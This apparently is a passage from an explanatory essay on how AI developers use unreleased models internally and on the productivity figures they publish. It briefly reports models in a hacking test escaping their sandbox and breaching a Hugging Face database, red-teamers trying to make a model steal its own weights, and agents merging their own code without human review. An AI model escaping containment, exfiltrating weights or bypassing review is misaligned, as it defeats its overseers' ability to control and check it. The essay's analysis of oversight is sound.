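# Internal use of AI systems before release, and what it does to an organisation's capability

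## What internal deployment is and how it can change an organisation

Companies that develop artificial intelligence usually have their own staff use a new model before anyone outside the company can. Engineers write software with it and researchers run experiments with it, often for weeks or months. This practice is called internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety research organisation Apollo Research, defines it as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization".

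Internal deployment matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. By the time such a company releases a model to customers, its own staff may have used it for two months. They have probably finished some work faster. They have also seen the model fail and formed habits about which tasks to give it and how closely to check its output. Whether the company has become more capable depends on all of this, although the faster work is the easiest part to notice.

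### Models, agents and merged code

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing to predict what comes next, then trains it further to follow instructions. The model by itself can only write, so a coding agent adds software that carries out what it writes. If an engineer asks why a program crashes, for instance, the model might write a command to open a file. The software runs the command and returns the file's contents to the model as text. The model then writes an edit and a command to run the program's tests, and continues from the result. This can go on for hundreds of steps without anyone stepping in. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents. A session is one stretch of work between a person and an agent, and a transcript is the record of it. Delegation is handing a task to a model, with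 or without a later check.

An agent's code changes start out as proposals. A software company keeps its programs in a shared codebase, and engineers normally merge a change into it only after automatic tests have run and a second engineer has read and approved the change. Once the code is merged, the organisation has accepted it and will build on it, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. Stix and colleagues describe approval by a human engineer as the best practice for code that AI systems write, but a company can technically allow an agent to merge its own changes without this approval.

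### What counts as internal deployment

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, use "internal deployment" only for a system that already does useful work inside the company, as opposed to one still under development. This also excludes pre-deployment evaluations, in which a tester devises tasks to score a model. An internally deployed model works on real projects with unusual permissions and partly broken tools, where someone needs the work done and a mistake affects systems that colleagues depend on. Tests can do damage too. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models undergoing a test of hacking ability had escaped their isolated environment and broken into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools.

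Internal deployment differs from a company's use of AI that it has bought. A bank that buys an AI assistant for its staff faces some of the same choices about what to delegate and how to check it, but it usually cannot retrain the model, and other customers have often begun to find the product's faults by the time it arrives. A developer's staff use the model before anyone else and can talk directly to the people who trained it.

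External release begins when customers or the public get access to a model. Models often move from internal to external use gradually, and some are never released. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) treats internal deployment as an umbrella term for uses that may be temporary or permanent, in any department from legal to research, and with anything from close supervision to almost none.

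Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, would drop the word "exclusively" and define internally deployed models by the work they do. The term would cover any model that a developer uses for privileged tasks, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can use the same model. They would call models that are neither public nor used for such tasks "unreleased models". Their definition makes sense for judging danger, because a fault in the training pipeline does the same harm whether or not the model that caused it is on sale. The narrower definition, which keeps "exclusively", identifies the period when a company's own staff are almost the only people learning how a model behaves. Under that definition, figures on how a developer's staff use AI need some care,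 because they may mix released and unreleased models.

### Claude Mythos Preview, February to April 2026

Anthropic let staff use earlier models as soon as a version passed the company's tests during training. When results during the training of Claude Mythos Preview pointed to a large jump in ability, the company added a step. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic kept the first usable version out of coding agents for 24 hours while a small group ran about a dozen sets of checks. One check replayed a week of real requests that staff had given to coding agents. In another, security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The group found no sign of consistent hidden goals. Research leaders reviewed its recommendation, and an early version became available to staff on 24 February 2026.

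Anthropic used one of its models widely within the company. *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) lists research and development, model training, security and work on safeguards among the uses, some with frequent human involvement and some without. It describes the model as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a specialist hours or days.

In late March a misconfigured content system exposed draft announcements. *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (The Decoder, 2026) reported that Anthropic then confirmed it was already testing the model with select customers. Anthropic formally announced the model on 7 April. It offered access to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work and decided against general release, largely because the model could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in major operating systems and web browsers.

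*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, puts the internal period at six weeks or more, which matches the dates. The period of exclusive use was shorter, because some outside pilot users had early versions before the announcement. The model also changed during those weeks, as Anthropic altered the training several times in response to bad behaviour it saw. An engineer who had learned the quirks of the February version could not assume that they still held in April.

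Internal use before release is common. OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before releasing it in 2023, and Pistillo finds signs of the same practice with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview was unusual because its internal period did not end in a general release.

### How internal use differs from use by customers

Kwon and Casper write mainly about gaps in the regulation of internal deployment, but they also compare internal and external use by configuration, access and application.

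Configuration covers both the restraints on a system and its permissions. Customers get a model that refuses some harmful requests and sits behind content filters. Developers also keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and use them for research where refusals would get in the way. Unlike customers' chatbots, an internal system may also have permission to read the company's private code, change experimental code or start a training run.

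Access concerns how much of the system people and other programs can use or change. A customer goes through an interface that meters and logs each request. An employee may be able to connect the model to new tools or rewrite its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before any user's request. One AI system may also call on several others with little human involvement.

A company can use an internal system for work it would never open to outsiders, such as business strategy, detailed data on user behaviour or the design of the next model. Stix and colleagues classify such uses by how much of the work people hand over to the system. At the lowest level, an employee asks it a question or gets help with a task. At an intermediate level, the system does part of the work and a person acts on its output. At the highest level, it runs a project, or a large part of the organisation's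 work, and makes the decisions itself.

Much of this was originally inference. Stix and colleagues call their account of safeguards speculative because companies had published so little. The Mythos Preview documents partly support their account. The model worked as an autonomous agent with access to computing resources, and Anthropic concluded that it could not rely on limited permissions to rule out any of the routes to serious harm it had considered. But the model had no permission to manage access controls, and Anthropic monitored its internal use. Internal use can therefore combine wider permissions with its own safeguards, so "fewer restrictions" is too simple a description of at least this case.

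### Three parts of organisational capability

Organisational capability is what an organisation can reliably do. For a company that works with AI, it consists of the ability to produce work, check that work, and anticipate how its tools fail. A new model can improve some of these abilities and weaken others.

Suppose a team of engineers merges 40 changes a week and a colleague spends half an hour reading each one, for a total of 20 hours. The team then adopts a coding agent and merges 120 changes a week. Reading them as carefully as before would take 60 hours. If the team still spends only 20 hours, each change gets 10 minutes. Output has tripled, and the team now approves code that nobody has properly understood. That may do no harm for months, but when something breaks, fewer people will know how that part of the system works.

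The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real pressure. Stix and colleagues warned in 2025 that AI systems might produce code faster than people could comfortably oversee it. Anthropic describes a subtler problem, which is that better models can be harder to check. A more capable model often solves a task in ways that an average user finds less intuitive, so a casual look reveals less. It also usually succeeds, so people have less reason to look. Anthropic acknowledges that it came to use Mythos Preview with wider permissions and less frequent human involvement than earlier models. It compares the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but may put clients in greater danger because they follow the better guide up harder climbs.

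The team in the example might avoid a loss by spending some of the hours it has saved on reading, or by having a second model help with the review, as Anthropic does for proposed code changes. But somebody has to decide to do that, and a count of merged changes does not show that it is needed.

Internal use seems best placed to improve an organisation's knowledge of how its models fail. The 24-hour check on Mythos Preview missed the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only once staff were using the model under monitoring. Anthropic says this is because very long sessions are hard to simulate, many of the worst actions are rare, and a small group of testers cannot supply the variety of settings that a whole company does. OpenAI had a similar experience with a model that works alone for long periods, and paused access to it for a time, as The Indian Express reported in *OpenAI briefly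 hit pause on a powerful AI model* (2026). But Stix and colleagues point out that companies which discover a model's weaknesses by using it will tend to find them only after something has gone wrong, when staff have already built the model into their work.

### Why companies use their models first

Companies most readily cite testing as the reason for using a model internally before release. Staff can find faults before customers do, while the developer can still retrain the model or strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI said it used its six months with GPT-4 before release for safety research, risk assessment and revision. A company may also hold a model back because it is too dangerous to release freely, as Anthropic judged Mythos Preview to be, or too expensive to run. According to the leaked drafts, Mythos Preview was very costly to serve, and the company would work on its efficiency before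 any general release.

Companies may also keep a model internal because its work is valuable and they don't want rivals to have it. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked AI researchers what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who answered clearly, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release. These are opinions from a small sample. One participant expected companies to hold back their largest models because of their cost and the risk of distillation, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. The participant expected companies to distil the models themselves and sell the cheaper versions.

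Stix and colleagues also see a compounding advantage in using AI for AI research. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour these companies have. If a model can do part of their job, the company with the best model does research faster, gets a better model sooner, and uses it to develop the next. Suppose company A is six months ahead of company B, and A's new model makes research one and a half times as fast. If A keeps the model to itself, then by the time B has built an equal one, A has done nine months' worth of research at the old pace, and its lead has grown from six months of progress to nine. If A sells access on the first day, B speeds up too and the lead stays at six months. Each later model that A keeps to itself and that adds more speed widens the lead again. Stix and colleagues expect this "winner takes all" dynamic to tempt companies into releasing less. They also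 expect people to find it harder to understand and control the models this cycle produces, so the company producing the most research could be losing its ability to check that research.

How much internal deployment matters depends on how much it speeds up research and on whether rivals can catch up by other means. In 2025 the evidence was thin, consisting of a few models that companies had held back for months. In April 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview did not yet compress two years of AI progress into one, and that the model's improvement over its predecessors had come from sources other than AI-accelerated research. It was less confident in this judgement than it had been for any earlier model.

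Companies may also keep models internal because of safety concerns. Daily Sabah, in *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, relayed an Axios report that staff at both companies were debating whether future frontier models should stay internal because they might be too dangerous to release. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Withholding a model would also give the company the same private head start that Stix and colleagues feared, whatever the motive.

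## Choosing which work to give to a model

When a company gives its staff a new model, each of them has to decide which tasks to hand over. Besides the model's test scores, they have to consider how long a task would take by hand, how long it would take to explain, and how hard it would be to notice a mistake.

### Anthropic's study of its own staff

*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, December 2025) examines how the company's engineers and researchers decide which work to give to a model. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of them and interviewed 53 of the respondents at length. It also analysed 200,000 transcripts of staff sessions with Claude Code from February and August that year.

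Posts in the company's chat channels brought in 68 of the survey responses. The researchers also chose 20 varied teams from the organisation chart and directly messaged 207 people on those teams, of whom 64 (31%) replied. They interviewed the first 53 people to respond.

Anthropic acknowledges that employees with strong feelings about Claude, good or bad, were probably more likely to answer its staff survey. The survey was also not anonymous. The *Claude at Work Survey* asks for each person's name and team near the start, so employees were telling colleagues how useful they found their own company's product. Anthropic warns that they may have exaggerated, and may have misremembered how they worked 12 months earlier.

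The questionnaire also limits the precision of the results, because staff answered questions about shares of work by choosing one of five ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%. Anthropic reports that staff used Claude in 59% of their work on average, up from 28% a year before, but these averages are based on ranges, not exact percentages.

Transcripts do not depend on anyone's memory, but the way Anthropic sampled them lets it compare only the mix of tasks in the two periods, not the amount of work. A rise in the share of sessions about new features could mean that staff are building more features, or just that they are using Claude Code less for other things.

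### What staff delegated and what they kept

Debugging was the most common use of Claude. In the survey, 55% of respondents used it every day to debug, 42% to understand existing code, and 37% to build new features. Design and planning were among the least frequent uses. The transcripts showed a roughly similar pattern.

Teams used Claude Code for different kinds of work. Nearly half of the security team's use was for understanding code, mainly to work out its security implications. More than half of the pre-training team's use was for building new features, often to run extra experiments. Employees in non-technical jobs mostly used it for debugging, such as fixing network problems.

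In the interviews, people gave fairly consistent reasons for delegating tasks to Claude. They delegated work that was easy to check or that stood apart from the rest of a project, and code whose quality did not matter much, such as a script they would run only once. They also gave Claude simple work in unfamiliar areas. One engineer who knew little about Git and Linux, standard tools for managing code and running servers, relied on it for both. People also delegated work they found boring, and on average, respondents said that they would not have enjoyed doing 44% of their Claude-assisted work themselves.

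Employees kept for themselves tasks that needed strategic thinking, knowledge of the organisation or what they called "taste". They also kept work that was quicker to do than to explain. One person did not use Claude for anything that took less than ten minutes. Another described a "cold start problem", in which Claude began each task without the engineer's extensive knowledge of how the team's code worked.

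Staff disagreed about whether to use Claude inside or outside their own expertise. It can save more time on unfamiliar work, but people spot its mistakes more easily in areas they know. A security engineer called one of Claude's proposals "really smart in the dangerous way", and someone with less experience might have accepted it.

More than half of the respondents said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work. This is the study's most quoted result about delegation, but it is imprecise. The lowest range on the questionnaire was 0–20%, so an engineer who could hand over nothing gave the same answer as one who could hand over a fifth. The questionnaire also didn't define "fully delegate", which some respondents may have taken to mean work that needs no checking, and others work that needs only a light check. Still, the result fits the interviews, in which people said they used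 Claude for most of the day but went back and forth with it and checked what it produced.

*How Anthropic teams use Claude Code*, a booklet published by Anthropic, gives examples of how teams divide work between themselves and the model. The engineers who build Claude Code let it run unattended on prototypes and on features at the edges of the product. They start from a clean saved copy of the code so that they can discard the result, and they take over when the work is about 80% done. For changes to the product's core logic, they write detailed instructions and watch it work. Finance staff who could not program described the steps of a report in plain text, and Claude Code ran the queries and produced the spreadsheet. Anthropic interviewed its heaviest users and wrote the booklet for organisations that might adopt the tool, so it gives little space to failures.

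### When delegation saves time

A simple calculation can explain most of these choices. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a task takes an engineer 60 minutes by hand. With a model, writing the prompt takes 5 minutes and checking the result takes 15. In 30% of cases the result is no good and the engineer does the whole task by hand, which adds an average of 18 minutes (30% of 60). The expected time with the model is 5 + 15 + 18 = 38 minutes, so delegating the task saves 22 minutes on average.

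Prompting and redoing together cost 23 minutes on average, which leaves 37 minutes for checking before the total reaches 60. If checking takes longer than that, the engineer loses time by delegating. In general, let T be the time by hand, p the time to prompt, c the time to check and r the share of attempts that someone has to redo. Delegation saves time when

c < (1 − r) × T − p

The table applies this to other tasks, again with invented numbers. Times are in minutes, and 30% of attempts fail in every row.

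| Task | By hand | Prompt | Check | Expected time with model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 60 | 5 | 15 | 38 | saves 22 |
| Same task, hard to check | 60 | 5 | 40 | 63 | loses 3 |
| Throwaway script | 60 | 5 | 2 | 25 | saves 35 |
| Very short task | 10 | 5 | 3 | 11 | loses 1 |
| Task in code the engineer knows well | 30 | 10 | 15 | 34 | loses 4 |

The model is equally good at all five tasks, but delegation is worthwhile for only two of them. A throwaway script is a good candidate because the engineer can check it at a glance. In familiar code, the engineer can do the work by hand faster than they can write down all the context the model would need. Anthropic notes that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that AI slowed developers down under similar conditions, in large codebases they already knew well.

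*GDPval* (2025) measures some of these quantities for other professional work, using tasks from many occupations. It estimates the savings for an expert who gets a draft from the model, reviews it, and does the task personally if no draft is good enough. On its main set of tasks, an expert took 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review a draft. GPT-5 produced a draft in about four and a half minutes, and graders preferred the draft to the expert's own work 39% of the time.

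*Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses these figures to estimate the range of possible speed gains from one attempt per task. An expert who accepted every draft would spend about 113 minutes on each task and work 3.56 times as fast as before. An expert who redid the 61% of drafts that graders had not preferred would spend about 360 minutes and work only 1.12 times as fast. The true figure lies between the two and depends on how many of the non-preferred drafts were good enough to use. Even if GPT-5 had produced its drafts instantly, the upper limit would have risen only to about 3.7, because reviewing a draft takes more than a quarter as long as doing the work. The hundredfold gain in GDPval's announcement counts only the model's time.

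### Longer runs and fewer corrections

The conditions for delegation change as models improve. In the transcripts from Anthropic's study, the longest unbroken run of tool calls (single actions by the agent, such as editing a file or running a command) in a session averaged 9.8 in February 2025 and 21.2 in August. Over the same six months, the number of times a person wrote to the agent fell from 6.2 to 4.1 per session. Task difficulty rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a scale from 1 (basic edits) to 5 (work that would take an expert weeks or months). Building new features rose from 14% of use to 37%, and design and planning rose from 1% to 10%.

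Anthropic suggests that people were handing over more complex work and that Claude needed less oversight. That is plausible, but Claude Code first became available outside the company in February 2025, as a research preview, so the comparison starts with a very new tool. The models improved over those six months, and presumably so did the software around them and people's skill at using it. The transcripts cannot show how much each of these contributed, or whether people who wrote fewer messages were checking less or checking after the session instead.

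Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were the most capable models available when Anthropic collected the August data, and it has replaced both several times since. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that between August and December 2025, human interventions per internal session fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended problems, up 50 percentage points in six months.

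An improvement of that size can reverse a decision about whether to delegate. In the invented example, if 74% of attempts fail, the expected time is just over 64 minutes and the engineer should do the task by hand. If 24% fail, the expected time is about 34 minutes. The real effect is probably smaller, because an unsuccessful session often produces something usable. The success rate is also uncertain. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions and counted one as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction, so a session with a mistake the user didn't notice could have counted as a success.

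In 2025, staff kept most design decisions. By mid-2026, Anthropic says, people supplied the goal and Claude found the method, but Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue still had large gaps. One test used 129 moments in real research sessions where the researcher had taken a wrong turn. Various models read the record up to that point and proposed a next step, and a copy of Claude that could see how the session ended chose between the model's step and the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64%. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20%. Researchers cannot tell in advance whether their own choice is a good one, so these results do not yet justify letting a model choose the direction.

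### Codex at OpenAI

OpenAI's evidence comes from usage logs, so it shows more about what people did than about why they did it. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares Codex use among people with personal accounts, employees of client organisations, and OpenAI's own workers.

By June 2026 nearly 98% of OpenAI's employees used Codex, up from roughly 40% the previous August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex*. Codex accounted for 99.8% of the text that staff generated with Codex and ChatGPT, measured in tokens. Heavy users dominate that figure, and OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) puts Codex's share for the average worker at more than 85%. Both figures probably overstate how much work had moved to Codex, because an agent writes out commands and edits at every step and so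 produces more text than a chatbot answering a question.

Engineers switched to Codex first, and by December 2025 it accounted for most of the average engineer's AI use. The legal and recruiting departments still hardly used it in January 2026. Codex's share of those departments' tokens rose slowly to about 20% by early April, then to about 75% within a month. Finance also switched around April.

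The tool had improved by then, but Johnston and colleagues add that OpenAI was also running training sessions and gathering regular feedback as part of a wider effort to get staff to use Codex. The paper therefore does address whether the company encourages its employees to use the product, which The Next Web criticised it for omitting, though it gives little detail on how hard OpenAI pushed. The Next Web also objects, with more reason, that all the figures come from the company that sells Codex and measure how much people use it, not what that use is worth. All six authors list OpenAI as an affiliation, and two of them, who also hold university posts, worked on the paper as paid contractors.

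Johnston and colleagues do not present OpenAI as typical. Its staff can use the models without limits, know them unusually well and often work close to the systems under development. At client organisations, only 17% of active users had used Codex in the preceding 28 days, and it produced 1.9% of the average legal worker's tokens. For the average lawyer or recruiter at OpenAI, that share was above 85%. Legal staff at OpenAI and at its clients could use the same product, so most of the difference probably comes from training, expectations and access to the right files. OpenAI's staff may also have had unreleased models, and the figures do not show use of those models separately.

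Staff also took on work outside their own jobs. Measured by tokens, more than a quarter of Codex use by people in business functions was engineering or coding, including automating routine steps, converting data and debugging. The calculation also helps explain this, because someone in finance who would need two days to write a script gains a lot from delegating it, even if the model fails half the time. But that person may be unable to check the script properly, which is relevant to the disagreement among Anthropic's staff about working outside one's expertise.

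People now hand models more work at a time. In its 2025 booklet *How OpenAI uses Codex*, OpenAI said the tool worked best on well-defined tasks that would take a person about an hour, or a few hundred lines of code. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee had Codex running for a total of two and a half hours. The heaviest 1% of users recently averaged about 71 hours a day or more by running several agents in parallel. In one week that June, 29% of OpenAI's Codex users had five or more agents running at once. Only 11% never ran more than one, compared with about two-thirds of users outside the company.

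Running agents in parallel changes the calculation, which so far has ignored the time the model takes to work. If the agent in the example needs 30 minutes, an engineer who waits for it spends 68 minutes on average, longer than doing the task by hand, while one who works on something else in the meantime still spends only 38 minutes on the task.

Attention then becomes the limit. At 38 minutes per task, an engineer can handle about 12 tasks in an eight-hour day, compared with 8 by hand, and adding agents does not raise that number. While one of five agents runs, the engineer needs about two and a half hours to deal with the other four. If the runs are shorter than that, finished work piles up or the engineer starts to check less carefully. The usage logs record how many agents people run, but not how well they check the results.

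### A product with no hand-written code

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an experiment in which a team at OpenAI had Codex write every line of a new software product, including its tests, documentation and release tools, instead of choosing which work to delegate. The team started from nothing in late August 2025. Five months later, the product had about a million lines of code and hundreds of users inside OpenAI, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 sets of changes. The team grew from three engineers to seven during that time.

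Lopopolo estimates that writing the product by hand would have taken ten times as long. No second team wrote it by hand, so there is nothing to compare the estimate with, and a team doing that might have needed far fewer than a million lines.

Progress was slow at first because Codex lacked the tools and instructions it needed, and supplying them became the engineers' main job. They broke large goals into small pieces and described each piece in a prompt. If Codex failed, they worked out what was missing, such as a tool, a rule or an explanation, instead of repairing the code themselves. They then had Codex add the missing item to the project, where later runs could use it.

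The team first put all its guidance into one long instruction file. This worked badly because the file left less room for the task in the model's context window and soon went out of date. They replaced it with a short file of about 100 lines that pointed to more detailed documents. They also had to add decisions made in chat to those documents, because Codex had no access to the chat. The team set strict rules about which parts of the program could depend on which others, and had Codex write automatic checks to enforce them. When a check rejects some code, the error message includes instructions for fixing it, so Codex can correct the code without help.

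As Codex wrote more code, human testing became the bottleneck, so the engineers let Codex do more of the testing. Each run got its own copy of the application, with a browser to operate it and access to its logs and performance measurements, so that Codex could reproduce a bug, fix it and confirm the fix. The engineers also handed over review. Agents review each other's changes, people may read them but don't have to, and Codex often merges its own code. The engineers have therefore dropped the usual rule that a second engineer approves every change.

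The team put a lot of effort into building automatic checks so that each later check would take very little. Suppose building them takes 100 hours and cuts the time needed to check a task from 15 minutes to 5. The team recovers those hours after 600 tasks, so the work is worthwhile for a product with 1,500 merged changes but pointless for a one-off script.

The experiment also created extra work that a calculation for a single task would leave out. Codex copied patterns already in the code, including bad ones, and the code became messier. For a while the team spent every Friday, a fifth of the week, cleaning it up. Spread over the tasks in the invented example, that time would raise the average from 38 minutes to 47.5 and cut the saving from 22 minutes to 12.5. The engineers later wrote down their standards as rules and set Codex to look regularly for violations and propose corrections. A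 person can review most of these corrections in under a minute.

Lopopolo writes that merging code with so few barriers would be irresponsible on a project with a low volume of changes, and that other teams should not expect the same results without a similar investment. The team does not yet know whether the code's structure will hold up over years. Unlike most teams, it could design the product around the agent from the first day, and nearly all its users were colleagues, for whom a fault was probably only an inconvenience. An old system with paying customers would be a much harder test of the approach.

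### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation, like GDPval's time estimates, assumes that checking catches every failure. As *Counting the Bandages* points out, any review of finite length misses something. Suppose that out of 100 delegated tasks the engineer accepts 70, that 7 of those contain a mistake the check missed, and that each mistake later takes four hours to find and repair. The repairs add about 17 minutes to the average task, bringing it to 55, so most of the 22-minute saving disappears. People also make mistakes in code they write by hand, so only the extra mistakes should count against the model. But a team that does not trace faults to their origin cannot know how many extra there are. The risk of missed mistakes makes work with quick and reliable checks more attractive than the simple calculation implies.

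Judging each task separately ignores its effect on later ones. An engineer who spends an hour on a difficult bug may need only half an hour for a similar one later, and some of Anthropic's interviewees worried about losing that kind of practice. But people also get better at delegating. Among all Claude Code users, including customers, Anthropic found that newer users let the agent work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had used it for around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have switched from approving every step to watching for problems, although they may also have been attempting harder tasks.

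Some delegated tasks would not have been done by hand, so delegating them saves no time. Anthropic's staff estimated that 27% of their work with Claude was of this kind, including documentation, extra tests, dashboards for exploring data and small repairs to irritating tools. Delegating such a task always takes some time, so whether it is a good idea depends on what the result is worth.

Choosing tasks well also makes the tool look more useful in the records than it is across all the work. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), based on sessions by seven of its own technical staff, warns that transcripts leave out the tasks people do without AI. Suppose an engineer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI, delegates the five that are easiest to check, and finishes each of those in 38 minutes. The transcripts would show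 a saving of 37%, but the engineer would have saved only 18% over all ten tasks.

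## What company records show about output

Anthropic and OpenAI have published many figures on how much their staff get done with AI, ranging from a 50% gain in productivity to 45 times as much code. The figures differ so widely mainly because they measure different things. Some measure how much staff use agents, while others measure the resulting code or experiments, how often agents succeed, or how much more people think they achieve.

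The companies also choose what to publish and when. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost wholly dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Anthropic published its fullest account, *When AI builds itself*, in June 2026, days after filing confidential papers to sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that some observers suspected hype. Several of the newest figures come from the share prospectus. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, but the company also wants it to make its product look good.

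### Money and hours spent on agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 the median member of its research organisation used more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. At that rate, use over 250 working days comes to more than $150,000. Use at the 90th percentile was above $7,000 a day. These figures measure use rather than output, since an agent that works for an hour without making progress can cost more than one that fixes the problem in five minutes.

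OpenAI also compared the total running time of its researchers' agents with the researchers' own working time. The agents' total was smaller until June 2026, but by mid-August the research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, this means 24.8 hours of agent running time for each eight-hour human day, including the time of agents that other agents start. A researcher who runs six agents for a little over four hours each reaches that ratio regardless of how much useful work the agents finish. OpenAI has since repeated the figure in an essay about what businesses can do with AI, where readers could easily take "agent-workdays of effort" to mean finished work.

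Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. If that number held day and night, the agents would work 90,000 eight-hour days every day, or about 17 for each of the 5,300 employees Anthropic had at the end of September. That is more than five times OpenAI's ratio. The companies may count agents differently, though, so this doesn't show that Anthropic gets five times as much from its agents. For example, one company might count the three hours an agent spends waiting for a test to finish, while the other might not.

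The monthly value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude first exceeded the company's monthly personnel expenses in April 2026 and grew more than 250-fold between January and September, according to its prospectus, as reported in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The value is based on the prices customers pay, which are presumably higher than Anthropic's cost of running the model, and the personnel expenses leave out pay in shares. Both choices make AI use look larger relative to spending on staff.

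A version of this measure could still be useful. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking capital's share of spending on AI research, which would show how far companies are moving money from people to computing. For this, Anthropic would need to publish the actual cost of its internal AI use and its full staff costs, including equity.

### Who writes the code

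By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure is the share of lines reaching Anthropic's production codebase that the company can attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because the tracking has gaps and the remaining lines include code that other software generated.

Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written* reports that Anthropic's chief financial officer gave a figure of "90%-plus" at about the same time. The two figures don't conflict, because the leadership's estimates also cover scripts and experimental code that never reach production. The prospectus puts Claude's share of "contributions" to the codebase in September 2026 at more than 90%, but Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out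 that it does not define a contribution. Claude's share may have risen since May, or Anthropic may have counted more kinds of code, as its leadership's estimates do.

Google's figure for the share of its new code written by AI was 25% in October 2024, 50% in late 2025 and 75% in April 2026. Microsoft's chief executive has given a figure of 20% to 30%, but that is for the code in the company's repositories and some of its projects. A large company's repositories hold many years of old code, so that share would stay low for a long time even if AI wrote every new line. Other companies count any code that a person wrote with AI assistance. Ranking companies by these percentages therefore makes little sense.

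The share of code written by Claude also doesn't show who made the decisions. An engineer might specify a change in detail, reject two attempts and accept the third, and every line would still count as Claude's. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged the model to be well below its human engineers at automated AI research and development, although Claude was already writing most of the company's code.

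### How much code each engineer produces

Anthropic's 2025 study of its staff included one count from company records. When the engineering organisation adopted Claude Code, the number of merged pull requests per engineer per day rose by 67%. A pull request is a set of changes that someone submits for merging, and it can contain a whole new feature or one corrected word. Anthropic says the rise roughly corroborates the 50% productivity gain that staff reported. The support is weak because Anthropic had no comparable group of engineers working without the tool, and because agents make it easy to submit small repairs that engineers would otherwise put off. Such repairs made up 8.6% of Claude Code tasks in the study.

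The June 2026 report counts lines of code instead. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Elsewhere the report gives the baseline as 2021–2025, which includes a year when output was already climbing. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines measure quantity rather than quality. If a model takes 200 lines to do what a careful engineer would do in 50, the count quadruples even though the program does no more. Many of Anthropic's staff, though not all, thought that Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

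The prospectus reports a much larger increase, with the average daily volume of code per engineer in the three months to the end of September more than 45 times the 2024 level. Some of the jump from 8 to 45 is probably real, since models improved and staff ran more agents. But the June figure describes code merged by a typical engineer, while the prospectus gives an average of code "contributed". A few very heavy users can pull up an average. If nine engineers in ten produced 8 times as much as in 2024 and the tenth produced 378 times as much, the average would be 45.

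If people write all the code that Claude doesn't, the volumes and shares together imply that engineers type more than they did in 2024. Suppose an engineer wrote 100 lines a day that year, almost all by hand. At eight times that volume, with Claude writing 80%, 160 of the 800 lines are left. At 45 times, with Claude writing 90%, 450 of the 4,500 lines are left. Engineers who now mostly direct and review are surely not typing four and a half times as much as they used to, so either Claude's true share is well above 90% or other software generates much of the rest. If people still typed 100 lines a day, Claude's share would be 87.5% in the first case and about 98% in the second, so a high share barely moves even when the volume of code grows more than fivefold.

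### Experiments and requests for help

Research teams use code to run experiments. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 and in August reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, even though the company had paused part of its training until early that month.

Codex use spread during the rise, but OpenAI's computing power also grew a lot over the same period, and more computing power allows more experiments with or without agents. The count also gives a ten-minute trial the same weight as a week-long run. An agent that launches 20 variations of one idea adds 20 to the total, although a good researcher might have needed only three.

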